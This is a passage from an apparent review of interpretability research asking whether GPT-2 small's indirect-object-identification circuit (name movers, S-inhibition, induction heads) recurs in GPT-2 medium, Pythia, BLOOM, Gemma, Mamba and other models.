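The claim that generalizes best across models is therefore that ordinary transformers with at least two layers develop induction heads, which often help the model repeat text exactly. How much these heads contribute to learning a task from examples depends on the model's size and architecture and on whether the task can be solved by copying. Measuring their contribution in a new model requires ablating them and testing the model on the task itself, preferably in a way that separates their effect from that of FV heads.

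## Does the indirect-object-identification circuit recur in GPT-2 medium and the Pythia models?

Wang and colleagues took a first look at GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers of 16 heads. They ran the first step of their search, path patching from each head to the logits, and again found that only a few heads directly affected the choice between the names. Unlike the name movers in GPT-2 small, some of these heads did not attend to the two names. The team took this as a sign of more complex behaviour and left the rest of the circuit to later work.

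Two other teams have since traced the circuit further, one in GPT-2 medium and one in the Pythia models, and both concluded that these models solve the task in much the same way as GPT-2 small. Their evidence is stronger for the later steps of the circuit than for the earlier ones. One class of heads can also have the opposite effect to the one it has in GPT-2 small.

### Tracing the circuit in GPT-2 medium

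Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, wanted to compare the IOI task with a second task that GPT-2 small does badly, so they first had to find the IOI circuit in GPT-2 medium. In one of their 1,000 prompts, Matthew and Robert have fun at school, and the model has to complete "Robert gave a ring to". GPT-2 medium preferred the correct name (here "Matthew") in all 1,000.

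They followed the original path-patching procedure closely but chose a different kind of alternative sentence. Instead of inserting three unrelated names, they changed who does the giving ("Matthew gave a ring to"), which makes "Robert" the correct answer. They worked backwards in three steps:

1. Patching each head's direct route to the logits picked out the name movers, among them 14.14, 15.14, 16.15, 17.4, 18.5 and 19.15. The more these heads attend to "Matthew", the more they raise its logit.
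2. Patching into the name movers' queries picked out three S-inhibition heads: 12.3, 13.4 and a third that the paper gives as 13.13 in some places and 13.14 in others.
3. Patching into the S-inhibition heads' values picked out induction heads and duplicate token heads. The most important of these also showed the expected attention patterns on repeated random tokens.

These are the same steps in the same order as in GPT-2 small. The S-inhibition heads are also at a similar relative depth, near the middle of both models (layers 12 and 13 of 24 in GPT-2 medium, layers 7 and 8 of 12 in GPT-2 small). GPT-2 medium has more name movers, and many heads in its last third contribute to the copying. In the second step, the choice of which name movers to patch into made no noticeable difference, so the same S-inhibition heads seem to steer the whole group.

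Merullo and colleagues say that all the components of the original circuit are active in GPT-2 medium, but they don't name any previous token heads or backup name movers. In GPT-2 small, Wang's team found the previous token heads by patching into the induction heads' keys, and the backup name movers by ablating the ordinary name movers. The three steps above include neither test. Merullo's team also reports no faithfulness score for the circuit, so we can't compare its faithfulness with the 87% reported for GPT-2 small.

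A different kind of test supports the name mover label. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) classifies heads by their weights alone. It classified all of the name movers that Merullo's team had identified in GPT-2 medium as heads that copy names. In GPT-2 small, its classifications matched the original labels, with the three name movers copying names and the two negative name movers suppressing them. All five heads also implement many other relations between words.

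### A negative name mover that helps

The biggest difference Merullo's team found is in the negative name movers. In GPT-2 small, these heads attend to the correct name and lower its logit. GPT-2 medium has one active negative name mover, 19.1, which instead attends to the second mention of the repeated name, "Robert", and lowers its logit, helping the model choose "Matthew". When the team patched each head's direct path to the logits, no other head had a larger effect than 19.1.

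Like the negative name movers in GPT-2 small, head 19.1 lowers the logit of the token it attends to, but it attends to a different token. Classifying the heads by output weights alone would therefore group them together, even though their effects on the logit difference have opposite signs.

The head also has different connections. Patching into its queries picked out heads 16.0, 18.2 and 18.9, most of which do not steer the name movers. The team found no obvious pattern in what 16.0 and 18.2 attend to. They suggest that a larger model may be able to steer its positive and negative name movers separately, while GPT-2 small directs both kinds to the same name, but they leave testing this to future work.

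Head 19.1 has a large effect on the output but attends to only one of the two names, so it may be one of the heads that puzzled Wang's team. GPT-2 medium may also have negative name movers of the original kind. McDougall and colleagues tested all of its heads for copy suppression, and the two that stood out most were among the three most negative heads on the IOI task. If "negative" here means working against the correct name, GPT-2 medium has both helpful and harmful heads of this class.

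The boundary between classes is also less clear in GPT-2 medium. S-inhibition head 12.3 lowers the logit of the name it attends to, as a negative name mover does, while the other two S-inhibition heads do not. Head 12.3 has some direct effect on the answer in addition to its effect on the name movers.

### Using the same heads for another task

Merullo's team then used the circuit to study the Colored Objects task. The prompt contains a solved example, followed by a list of three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and a question about the colour of one of them. GPT-2 medium always answered with one of the three listed colours, but it chose the right one only 49.6% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing.

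The team compared the most important 2% of heads at each step of the two circuits. Of the 32 heads that appeared in at least one circuit, 25 appeared in both. The IOI circuit alone contained the three S-inhibition heads and head 19.1, and the Colored Objects circuit alone contained three "content gatherer" heads, which pass on which object the question is about. Both circuits begin by detecting a repeated word (in Colored Objects, the pencil appears in the list and again in the question) and end with name movers copying a word from the prompt. The signal in between steers the name movers away from a word in the IOI task and toward one in Colored Objects.

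The S-inhibition heads are also active in Colored Objects, but they spread their attention over all the colours and slightly harm performance. The team therefore forced these three heads and head 19.1 to split their attention equally between the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, and no previously correct answer became wrong. Changing only the S-inhibition heads raised accuracy to 81.5%, and changing only head 19.1 raised it to 78.1%.

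This experiment shows that the S-inhibition heads can steer the name movers away from words other than names. The name movers' attention to the wrong colours fell by 8.7 percentage points on average, as the account of the IOI circuit predicts. The link between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers therefore seems to be a general mechanism for choosing between words in the prompt, rather than one that GPT-2 medium learned only for sentences about giving. However, the researchers picked out the wrong colours themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that GPT-2 medium could reach 93.7% on its own.

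Tasks with a different structure share less of the circuit. When GPT-2 medium names the capital of a country, 4 of its 7 mover heads also belong to the IOI circuit, but the earlier steps rely mostly on MLPs. When it must complete a date with a year later than the one in the prompt, only 3 of the 18 components, the induction heads 6.15, 7.2 and 9.9, also belong to the IOI circuit.

Merullo's team traced only the last step in GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 XL. In GPT-2 Large, at least five of the ten heads with the largest direct effect on the IOI answer are name movers. In GPT-2 XL, four of the top ten are name movers and one is a negative name mover. This suggests that the larger GPT-2 models also produce the answer by copying it from the prompt, but it doesn't show how their name movers select the right name.

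### Finding circuits in Pythia

Tigges and colleagues asked whether a circuit found in a small, fully trained model also exists in larger models and at other points in training. They searched for circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. These models suit the question because EleutherAI released 154 snapshots of each one, taken over 300 billion tokens of training.

Patching every component separately at every snapshot would have taken too long, so they used a faster, approximate method called edge attribution patching with integrated gradients. An edge is a connection between two components, such as the route from one attention head to a later head's queries. The method estimates how much the model's performance would change if that connection carried its value from an altered sentence. As in the GPT-2 medium study, the altered sentence changed who does the giving.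 Gradients provide these estimates for all connections at once, so the amount of computation doesn't grow with the number of connections.

The team then looked for the smallest set of high-scoring connections that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance. They used 70 sentences from the original IOI generator, because more sentences took up more memory without significantly improving the results. The search required every circuit to meet the 80% threshold, so that figure isn't comparable to the 87% that Wang's team measured for GPT-2 small after assembling their circuit. The circuits also differ in that those in Pythia include MLPs and specify individual connections.

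A faithful circuit could work completely differently from the one in GPT-2 small, so the team used path patching to trace what the heads do in the fully trained Pythia-160M. They found the three steps described earlier, then defined one ratio for each step to check for the same algorithm in other models and snapshots.

### The three ratios

Each ratio is the effect of the heads that fit a known description divided by the effect of all the heads that act at that step.

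**Writing the answer.** The team patches each head's direct route to the logits. A head counts as a name mover if its copy score, by the definition from the GPT-2 small study, is above 10%. It counts as a copy suppression head if copy suppression explains more than 10% of its effect. The ratio is

(absolute direct effects of name movers and copy suppression heads) ÷ (absolute direct effects of all heads)

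Suppose the name movers change the logit difference by 2.0, the copy suppression heads by 0.5 and all the unclassified heads by 1.0. The ratio is then 2.5 / 3.5, or 71%. The numerator also includes any negative name movers, and each head adds to it whether it helps or harms the answer.

To find the heads that steer the name movers, the team patches the path from each head to the name movers. A head counts as an S-inhibition head if removing its positional information lowers the logit difference and makes the name movers attend less to the correct name and more to the repeated one.

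To find the heads that detect the repeated name, the team patches the path from each head to the S-inhibition heads. They count a head as an induction head or a duplicate token head if it scores above average on the corresponding test and its attention pattern looks as expected for that type when inspected.

In the models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the ratio for writing the answer was above 70%, and the other two were generally above 50%. The tests covered every snapshot of Pythia-160M after the circuit had formed, and about a third of those snapshots in the larger models. The ratios stayed roughly level across these snapshots.

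These results are good evidence that familiar kinds of heads account for much of the effect at each step. But some of the criteria for a familiar head are easy to meet. In GPT-2 small, the name movers have copy scores above 95%, while an average head scores below 20%, so a cut-off of 10% excludes few heads that copy even slightly. An above-average induction score is also a weak requirement, which is probably why the team inspected the attention patterns as well. Even with these lenient criteria, a ratio of just over 50% means that heads without a known role could account for almost half of the effect at that step.

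### Where Pythia differs from GPT-2 small

Pythia-70M does not learn the IOI task, so the team left it out of the ratios. The circuit needs at least four layers, because information passes from a previous token head to an induction head, then to an S-inhibition head, then to a name mover. Pythia-70M has six layers, so a lack of depth alone probably doesn't explain the failure.

Pythia-160M solves the task without duplicate token heads, whereas the circuit in GPT-2 small, which has the same number of layers and heads, loses most of its logit difference without them. In Pythia-160M, the induction heads presumably detect the repetition on their own. The larger Pythia models do have duplicate token heads.

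The evidence for previous token heads in Pythia-160M is also weaker. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* re-examined the circuit that Tigges's team had found in that model, which has 14 heads in seven groups, including one previous token head, 2.6. An AI agent that ran its own experiments on this head did not consistently find the expected pattern, so the researchers checked the head on 150 texts from the Pile, the dataset used to train Pythia. It attended most to the preceding token in only 42% of cases. When Wang's team tested the two previous token heads in GPT-2 small on random tokens, both attended mainly to the preceding token.

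Copy suppression heads usually help the Pythia models identify the indirect object. Tigges's team explains that both names already have high logits by the time these heads act, and that the heads lower the logit of the name that occurs more often, which is "John" in the Mary and John sentence. However, *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* lists one helpful copy suppression head in Pythia-160M (8.9) and one harmful one (9.5).

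In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) independently found head 8.9. In three fully trained Pythia models, they replaced each head's output with an average and selected the head whose replacement reduced the logit difference most. In every model, that head attended to the second mention of the repeated name and lowered that name's logit.

| Model | Head | Attention to the second mention | Fall in logit difference when replaced | Accuracy after replacement |
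|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 8.9 | 0.93 | 2.66 | 78% |
| Pythia-410M | 12.12 | 0.34 | 1.76 | 90% |
| Pythia-1B | 11.0 | 0.53 | 1.59 | 99% |

Pythia-160M has a mean logit difference of 3.79, so replacing a single head removes about 70% of it. Copy suppression may not account for the whole drop, because S-inhibition heads also attend to the second mention of the repeated name, and replacing a head removes both its direct effect on the logits and its influence on later name movers. Head 8.9 may perform both copy suppression and S-inhibition, as head 12.3 seems to in GPT-2 medium.

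Head 19.1 in GPT-2 medium also takes the helpful form, so that form is not specific to Pythia. Dahiya and Blondin also report helpful suppressing heads in two GPT-2 models trained separately at Stanford, though their selection method could also have picked out S-inhibition heads there. On this evidence, GPT-2 small may be unusual in having negative name movers that mostly work against the right answer.

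The size of the circuit also changes. Tigges's team averaged the number of components in each model's IOI circuit over all its snapshots and found a correlation of 0.72 with model size. The range they studied includes only six model sizes, so the trend is only suggestive. They attribute it to more heads sharing the same role in larger models, which fits the many name movers in GPT-2 medium. A head-by-head comparison would therefore show differences between a small and a large model even if both used the same algorithm.

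There is now some causal evidence from the 6.9 and 12 billion parameter Pythia models, which Tigges's team did not search for circuits, but it doesn't identify any heads. Dahiya and Blondin replaced the residual stream at the second mention of the repeated name with its value from a sentence without a repetition. This reduced the logit difference by 4.12 in the smaller model and 3.96 in the larger one. Both models therefore depend on information at the position where the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small detects the repetition.

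### Different heads during training

The heads in a Pythia circuit can change even after the model has learned the task. The clearest example in the IOI circuit is head 4.6 in Pythia-160M, which acted as a name mover between about 4 and 30 billion training tokens and then stopped copying names. Tigges's team measured this with the copy score, which doesn't measure how much the head had contributed to the answer before it stopped.

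The team saw similar turnover among successor heads, which raise the probability of the next item in a series, such as "12" after "11". Late in training, head 5.9 lost this behaviour as head 11.0 gained more of it. The model's performance on the tasks did not fall during these changes. This could be because heads compensate for one another, as the backup name movers do in GPT-2 small, but the team did not investigate the cause.

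To measure turnover across the whole circuit, they compared its components at different snapshots, dividing the number of components that two circuits share by the number that appear in either. Circuits in larger models were generally more stable. Over training, each circuit became more similar to its final version, but some components kept changing between snapshots. The three ratios were much steadier than the list of components, which is the team's main evidence that the algorithm stays the same when the heads that carry it out change.

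That stability begins only once the circuit has formed. Dahiya and Blondin found that earlier in training, Pythia models temporarily predict the wrong name more often than the correct one. After 2,000 training steps, or about 4 billion tokens, Pythia-160M predicted the correct name in only 32% of sentences, even though it was still getting better at predicting text in general. The same drop below chance occurred in nine other training runs of the model with different seeds or data orders.

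To find the cause, they selected 21 of the model's 144 heads because their output made the answer worse at this stage. Replacing that output with an average from sentences without a repeated name raised the logit difference by 0.80. When the researchers changed the name that these heads read at its first mention, the heads promoted the new name instead, so they were copying the repeated name into the output. Head 8.9, which later suppresses that name, still gave the second mention less than 1% of its attention. A thousand steps later it gave the second mention 85%, and the model was recovering.

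Dahiya and Blondin then inserted the fully trained weights of head 8.9 into the model at step 2,000. This raised the logit difference from −0.75 to 0.85, closing 35% of the gap to its final value. The same experiment closed 68% of the gap in Pythia-410M and 41% in Pythia-1B. Suppressing the repeated name is therefore an important part of how these models learn the task, whereas based on GPT-2 small, we would have expected suppression to make the answer worse.

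### Replication or partial replication?

The table compares the seven classes of heads across the models. "Changed" means a class is present but has a different effect on the answer.

| Class | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 medium | Pythia, 160M to 2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | Present | Reported as active, no heads named | Uncertain: the head with this label in 160M shows the pattern inconsistently |
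| Duplicate token | Present | Present | Absent in 160M, present in larger models |
| Induction | Present | Present | Present |
| S-inhibition | Present | Present | Present |
| Name mover | Present | Present, in larger numbers | Present |
| Negative name mover or copy suppression | Present, lowers the correct name | Changed: head 19.1 lowers the repeated name | Changed: mostly lowers the repeated name, with one harmful head in 160M |
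| Backup name mover | Present | Reported as active, no heads named | Not established |

Merullo's team says GPT-2 medium learned the same circuit with small changes that improve its performance, and Tigges's team describes the differences within Pythia as small compared with the overall similarity. The case for replication is strong if the standard is algorithmic consistency, because every model that solves the task and that the teams traced in full carries out the same three steps in the same order. The Colored Objects experiment strengthens the case for GPT-2 medium, because the researchers predicted how the name movers would respond to an intervention on a different task.

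Judged against all seven classes of heads, the circuit has only partly replicated. Induction heads, S-inhibition heads and name movers have solid support in both GPT-2 medium and Pythia. Of the other four classes, one has a different effect, one is missing from the smallest Pythia model that does the task, and two have little evidence outside GPT-2 small. Sun and Toneva's comparison of internal representations also suggests limited similarity, with an average score of only 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models.

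The choice of description matters most when someone uses the original circuit to predict what will happen in another model. A researcher who expected head 19.1 to behave like the negative name movers in GPT-2 small would wrongly predict that removing it improves the answer, when it is the head that contributes most directly to the correct answer. But the same researcher could correctly predict that interfering with the S-inhibition heads would change where the name movers attend. "Partial replication" seems the more accurate description, as long as it is clear that the replicated part includes the central mechanism for choosing between the names.

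Tigges's team studied only simple tasks that small models can do, and they think it very possible that harder tasks, which allow more kinds of solution, would show different trends. They add that it is hard to verify that a circuit contains every relevant component, and that researchers rarely use the completeness test from the GPT-2 small study because it is demanding to run. Merullo's team says that there is no settled way to measure how similar two circuits are, and that they could not confirm how general the circuit is beyond the tasks they studied.

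GPT-2 medium is probably the easiest place to find the circuit again, since OpenAI trained it on the same data as GPT-2 small and used the same basic design. The Pythia models are a harder test, but they share data and design with one another, so finding the circuit in several of them is much weaker evidence than finding it in the same number of unrelated models.

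## Does the circuit recur in other model families, architectures and languages?

GPT-2 medium and the Pythia models are English-language transformers similar in design to GPT-2 small. Other researchers have looked for the IOI circuit in models that differ more: a Chinese model, multilingual models, Google's recent Gemma model, and a Mamba model, which has no attention heads. The evidence is weaker for models less similar to GPT-2 small. Only the study of English and Chinese has clearly passed peer review, at ICLR 2025. The results for OLMo and Gemma each rest on a single preprint, and the Mamba paper lists no venue.

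### A Chinese model built like GPT-2 small

*The Same but Different* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-2 small with CPM-distilled, a compressed version of a model trained only on Chinese. The two models have the same number of layers and heads, so any difference between their circuits must come from training, not architecture.

The team translated its IOI sentences into Chinese with ChatGPT, and native speakers checked the result. Like the English sentences, the Chinese ones introduce two names and repeat one of them, but they put the object before the verb, so the model has to predict the name right after "gave" instead of after "to". CPM-distilled assigned the correct name a higher probability than the other name in 84.5% of sentences, compared with 99.5% for GPT-2 small. The correct name was CPM-distilled's top prediction in only 57.5% of sentences.

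Zhang and colleagues traced the circuit with path patching, then ran the original study's tests on the heads they found. In CPM-distilled, heads 1.8 and 4.2 are duplicate token heads, 4.1 and 5.5 are induction heads, 7.0 is an S-inhibition head, and 8.9, 9.10 and 11.7 are name movers. When they ablated head 7.0, the name movers promoted both names instead of favouring the correct one. This is good evidence for the S-inhibition label because it shows the head's effect on the name movers as well as where it attends.

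The two circuits differ most in the heads that lower a name's logit. CPM-distilled has no negative name movers, but it has one head, 11.2, that helps the model answer correctly by lowering the logit of the repeated name. This head gets its information directly from the duplicate token heads rather than through the S-inhibition head. Zhang and colleagues suggest this difference as a starting point for studying when particular circuitry emerges in training. The training language is unlikely to be the cause, since GPT-2 medium and the Pythia models, all trained mainly on English, also have heads that help by suppressing the repeated name.

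The diagram comparing these two models omits previous token heads and backup name movers, which are both part of the original circuit in GPT-2 small. It does cover all three steps of the algorithm, and the two models meet the standard of algorithmic consistency for those steps.

### One circuit for two languages

Zhang and colleagues investigated whether BLOOM-560M, a multilingual model with 560 million parameters, had learned a separate circuit for each language. The model preferred the correct name in every English sentence and in 95% of the Chinese ones.

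They first used information flow routes, a method that measures how much each head contributes to the residual stream on a given sentence. Unlike path patching, it doesn't need an altered sentence for comparison. They counted how often each head's contribution passed a threshold over 50 sentences in each language. The counts for English and Chinese had a correlation of 0.72.

Some heads are active on almost any text, so part of this overlap is unrelated to the IOI task. As a control, the team compared the English IOI sentences with an English verb-tense task and found a correlation of 0.48. The evidence for a shared circuit is therefore the gap between 0.48 and 0.72, which is real but comes from one model and one control task.

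Path patching gave more specific support. Most of the important heads were the same in both languages, and they had the same roles. Counting the few that only one language uses, the circuit contains:

| Class | GPT-2 small | BLOOM-560M |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | 5 |
| Duplicate token | 3 | 3 |
| Induction | 4 | 10 |
| S-inhibition | 4 | 6 |
| Name mover | 3 | 11 |
| Negative name mover | 2 | 3 |
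| Total | 18 | 38 |

The table omits GPT-2 small's eight backup name movers because the BLOOM diagram has no such class. BLOOM-560M's circuit has about twice as many heads as GPT-2 small's, but it is a slightly smaller share of the model's heads (10% of 384, against 12.5% of 144).

Some of the labels look doubtful. One of the six S-inhibition heads, 22.3, is in a later layer than every listed name mover, so it can't affect any of them. The "negative name mover" label is also ambiguous, because Zhang and colleagues describe such heads as writing against the names without saying whether those in BLOOM mostly lower the logit of the correct name, as in GPT-2 small, or of the repeated one, as in GPT-2 medium. They also give no faithfulness score, so we don't know how much of BLOOM's performance the 38 heads account for.

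The team repeated the procedure on Qwen2-0.5B-instruct, a small Alibaba model fine-tuned to follow instructions. The resulting diagram has the same six classes of heads, with six heads classed as name movers. Four heads (9.6, 11.10, 11.11 and 11.13) appear as both duplicate token heads and induction heads, so the boundary between those two classes is less clear than in GPT-2 small. The circuit is shown in the paper's appendix with almost no discussion, so it is weaker evidence than the BLOOM result.

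The same study also found a difference between English and Chinese, which shows that its method doesn't always find shared circuits. English verbs usually change form in the past tense, while Chinese verbs don't. When the team removed the last few MLP layers of Qwen2-0.5B-instruct, the share of English past-tense prompts with the correct top prediction fell from 58% to 18%. In Chinese it hardly changed, from about 25% to 24%. The model seems to use the same components where the languages work alike and extra ones where one language needs an extra step.

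### Attention patterns in three models with a billion active parameters

Zhang's team worked backwards from the output, as Wang's team had done. Xu instead selected heads by where they attend, removed them as a group, and checked whether the model got worse, a shortcut that is much easier to apply to a new model. Xu tested Pythia 1B and two open models from the Allen Institute for AI, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each MLP layer consists of 64 smaller networks. Only eight of them process any given token, so the model uses about one billion of its seven billion parameters at a time.

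Xu looked for four attention patterns:

- **Previous token:** the head favours the preceding token by a factor of at least 100.
- **Induction:** the head favours the induction target by a factor of at least 50.
- **Name mover:** at the end of the sentence, the head attends more to the correct name than to either mention of the repeated one. Xu used the five most selective heads.
- **S-inhibition:** at the end of the sentence, the head attends at least twice as much to a mention of the repeated name as to the correct name. Xu used the five that attended to it most.

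The table shows how removing each group changed accuracy, in percentage points. Accuracy is how often the correct name is the model's top prediction among all tokens. For the last two groups, the figures in brackets are averages for ten random sets of heads from the same layers.

| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 90.4% | 87.8% | 58.6% |
| Previous token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
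| Induction | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Name mover | +7 (+2.7) | −17 (−9.6) | −18 (−0.5) |
| S-inhibition | −33 (−4.4) | −32 (−6.6) | +1 (−10.6) |

Every model has heads with the name mover pattern, but removing them clearly harms performance only in OLMoE. A head can attend to exactly the right place without the model's answer depending on it, which is the meaning of "pattern selectivity is not task-causal structure" in the preprint's title. Xu calls such heads correlates when the answer already seems to be in the residual stream before they act. Other heads are "interferers", whose removal improves performance.

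Previous token heads mattered most in Pythia, S-inhibition heads in OLMo, and name movers in OLMoE. Xu concludes that researchers should work out the circuit again for every model, and that asking for "the circuit" behind an ability is the wrong question at this scale.

The data don't fully support that conclusion. In GPT-2 small, all four kinds of heads act in sequence within one circuit. Damaging any step should reduce performance, by an amount that depends on how many other heads can compensate. Two models could therefore have the same circuit but differ in which heads reduce performance most when removed.

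Pythia 1B shows that removing groups separately can be misleading. Removing the name mover group raised accuracy by 7 points, and removing the S-inhibition group lowered it by 33. Removing both lowered it by 53 points, compared with about 26 if the effects were additive. The logit difference fell from 4.00 to −0.47, so the wrong name now had a slightly higher logit than the right one. The name mover group apparently matters in Pythia, but only when the S-inhibition group is also removed.

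Top-prediction accuracy also mixes choosing between the names with predicting a name at all, which Wang's team had deliberately separated. All three models already preferred the correct name to the wrong one in more than 99% of sentences. (Xu's corresponding figure for GPT-2 small is 57%, far below the original study's.) OLMoE's accuracy is lower because other words, such as function words, outranked both names in about 41% of sentences. Removing its previous token heads raised accuracy by 26 points, but nearly all of that gain must have come from these sentences, so it provides almost no evidence about how OLMoE chooses between the names.

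Removing OLMoE's S-inhibition heads left accuracy unchanged but reduced the logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95. Xu interprets this to mean that name movers determine which name wins and S-inhibition heads determine by how much, and recommends reporting both accuracy and logit difference. Given this result, heads that attend to the repeated name matter in all three models, so the models resemble the original circuit more than the headline conclusion suggests.

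The heads Xu labels as S-inhibition heads may not be S-inhibition heads in the original sense. Xu describes the ones in OLMo as directly lowering the logit of the repeated name, which is copy suppression. The S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small instead change where the name movers attend. Attention patterns can't distinguish the two mechanisms, and Xu did not trace the connections between heads. Xu's selection rule can also miss important heads. Head 11.0 had the largest effect of any single head in Dahiya and Blondin's test of Pythia-1B, but it is not among Xu's five S-inhibition heads for that model. Dahiya and Blondin measured slightly more attention to the repeated name in head 11.0 than Xu did in the strongest of the five.

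The early part of the circuit is harder to reconcile with GPT-2 small. Removing the previous token heads from Pythia 1B lowered its accuracy to about 8%. This is probably not just general damage, because removing the same heads had no effect on a task in which the model completes a date range with a later year. But the ten-set comparison with random heads doesn't cover this result. If the previous token heads worked through induction heads, as in GPT-2 small, removing the induction heads should also have hurt performance, but it lowered accuracy by only one point. In OLMo, removing either group made little difference.

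Duplicate token heads could explain why the induction heads matter so little, since both kinds of head provide much the same information in GPT-2 small. Xu didn't test duplicate token heads on this task, so it is still unknown whether the first step of the original circuit recurs in the three models.

The comparisons with random heads also deserve some caution. Removing OLMoE's name movers did 34 times as much damage as removing random heads, by far the highest ratio in the study, but mainly because removing random heads did almost none. The absolute gap is about 17 points, whereas OLMo's S-inhibition heads have a gap of 25 points and a ratio of only 4.8. OLMo's name movers are a weak case on either measure. Removing them caused a 17-point drop, but removing random sets of heads caused an average drop of 9.6 points, with a standard deviation of 8.8.

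### Weak name movers in Gemma-3-4B

The evidence for Gemma-3-4B, a 34-layer Google model, is a side result of *Test, then Route* (2026), a study of how models follow a rule given in the prompt, such as "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat". To find out whether a model assembles a new mechanism for such a rule or reuses one from training, Thavarasa and Sukumar compared the heads involved with those for the IOI task.

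To find the IOI heads, they used pairs of sentences in which the names swap roles, so that the correct answer changes. They replaced a head's output with its value from the other sentence and measured how far the logit difference moved towards that sentence's value:

recovery = (patched − original) ÷ (swapped − original)

In Gemma-3-4B, the highest recovery of any head was 0.27. If the logit difference were 4 in the original sentence and −4 after the swap, a head with that recovery would lower it from 4 to 1.84, so the model would still prefer the original answer. Three of the ten highest-ranked heads had a copy score of zero, so unlike the name movers in GPT-2 small, they do not copy the names they attend to.

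Thavarasa and Sukumar conclude that the circuit is distributed in this model. They may be right, but heads that can't copy probably shouldn't count as name movers. Replacing a head's whole output captures its influence on later heads as well as its direct effect on the answer. Some of the three heads could therefore be S-inhibition heads, which also act at the end of the sentence and influence the choice of name without copying it. The study did not check this or look for the earlier steps of the circuit.

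The recoveries from patching single heads can also be a poor guide to the effect of patching a group. On the rule-following task, the team patched all the late heads of the larger Gemma-3-12B at once and recovered only 0.09 of the effect. Patching ten selected heads recovered 0.58, so the others must have largely cancelled them out.

Three of the ten IOI heads (23.3, 26.3 and 29.4) were also among the heads that produce the answer in the rule-following task. None of the ten was in layers 20 to 22, where the model represents whether the rule's condition is true. The late heads may therefore be general-purpose heads for producing an answer from the prompt, like the name movers that GPT-2 medium uses for both names and colours. Thavarasa and Sukumar call their comparison of the two tasks suggestive rather than decisive, because the IOI heads they found were weak.

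### A bottleneck in Mamba

Mamba has no attention heads, so none of the seven classes of attention head can recur in it literally. In *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024) asked whether the methods would still work and what they would find instead. They used the 48-layer Mamba-370m, the smallest Mamba model to do well on the task, with about 96% accuracy on their sentences.

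Those sentences have three names instead of two. In one, Isaac, Lucas and Lauren go to the office, and the model has to complete "Lauren and Isaac gave a necklace to" with "Lucas". The researchers found that two-name sentences gave misleading results because the task was too simple. The third name makes the comparison with GPT-2 small less direct, since the model has to rule out two repeated names.

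Several experiments pointed to layer 39. In one, the researchers replaced the input to one layer at a time with its value from an altered sentence. Replacing the input to layer 0 or layer 39 had by far the largest effect. The model also failed when they deleted the output of either layer, although they could remove about half the layers, one after another, with little loss of accuracy. They found the same robustness in GPT-2 small.

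Ensign and Garriga-Alonso next tested which layers move information between tokens, as attention heads do in a transformer. They first blocked this movement in every layer by feeding in values from the altered sentence. They then restored the layers one by one, each time choosing the layer that helped most, until accuracy reached about 90%. Layers 39 and 15 were in every resulting set, and layer 39 was always chosen first. Layer 0 was in only 18% of the sets, so it seems to mostly process each token separately.

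Layer 39 stores each name one position late, at the token that follows it. Patching showed that this shift comes from the layer's own convolution, which mixes each token with the ones just before it, and not from an earlier layer. Wang, Ge and colleagues saw a similar delay when they studied induction in a smaller Mamba model. Neither team knows why this happens.

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso could also control the model's answer by editing the input to layer 39. For each name, they averaged this input at each of the five positions where a name can occur. Subtracting one name's average and adding another's changed the answer to the intended name more than 95% of the time.

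The averages from the first three name positions in a sentence are interchangeable, but they work much less well in the fourth and fifth positions, where the names appear for the second time. By layer 39, therefore, the model distinguishes a first mention from a repetition, or at least the first clause from the second. The layer's convolution reaches back only two tokens, too few to make this distinction, so an earlier layer must have moved the necessary information. That would correspond to the first step of the IOI circuit, although nobody has traced how Mamba does it.

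In GPT-2 small, the position of the first mention is the more important of the two signals that steer the name movers away from the repeated name. The interchangeable averages suggest that Mamba may not record that position and may instead exclude names by their identity. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso also mention that Mamba may encode position but be able to correct for a wrong value. They did not test which explanation is right.

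Layer 39 makes almost all of its contribution to the task at the last token, where the model produces its answer. In a circuit found by edge attribution patching, removing all of the layer's connections from other positions lowered accuracy only from 85.2% to 83.8%. The layer resembles the name movers in this respect, since they also bring a name to the end of the sentence. Later layers still have to turn this information into an answer, and the researchers left the study of that step for future work.

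They also ran two automated searches for the whole circuit. The first was edge attribution patching, the approximate method that Tigges's team used for Pythia. The second, ACDC, tests connections one at a time and removes those that make little difference. Together the searches reduced the model to a sparse network that still had 88% accuracy on new sentences, and they independently identified the shift in layer 39. But these methods only identify which connections matter, so we still don't know what most of the Mamba circuit's connections do.

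### Llama, Qwen and the continued use of GPT-2 small

Among the families behind many current open models, the most complete published circuit discussed here comes from a 2024 Qwen model with half a billion parameters. Researchers have extracted circuits for varied IOI prompts from Llama and larger Qwen models, but mainly to study how much a circuit depends on the prompt's wording.

Part of the reason is that GPT-2 small has become the standard test case for new methods. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding circuits, checks six search algorithms by comparing the heads they select with the classes that Wang's team identified in GPT-2 small. This comparison only works in a model whose heads researchers have already classified individually. Many papers on the IOI task therefore apply a new method to GPT-2 small instead of studying a new model. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*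 (2026) calls the circuit the closest thing to a known right answer in a realistic language model, but warns against assuming that heads divide as neatly into groups elsewhere.

### Which parts recur

| Model | Test | Found | Missing or unclear | Standard met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPM-distilled | Path patching, tests of individual heads | Duplicate token, induction, S-inhibition and name mover heads | Suppressing head lowers the repeated name; no previous token or backup heads shown | Algorithmic consistency |
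| BLOOM-560M | Path patching, information flow, tests of individual heads | Six classes, mostly shared by English and Chinese | Backup heads; share of performance explained | Algorithmic consistency |
| Qwen2-0.5B-instruct | Path patching | Six classes | Little detail beyond a diagram | Algorithmic consistency, on thin evidence |
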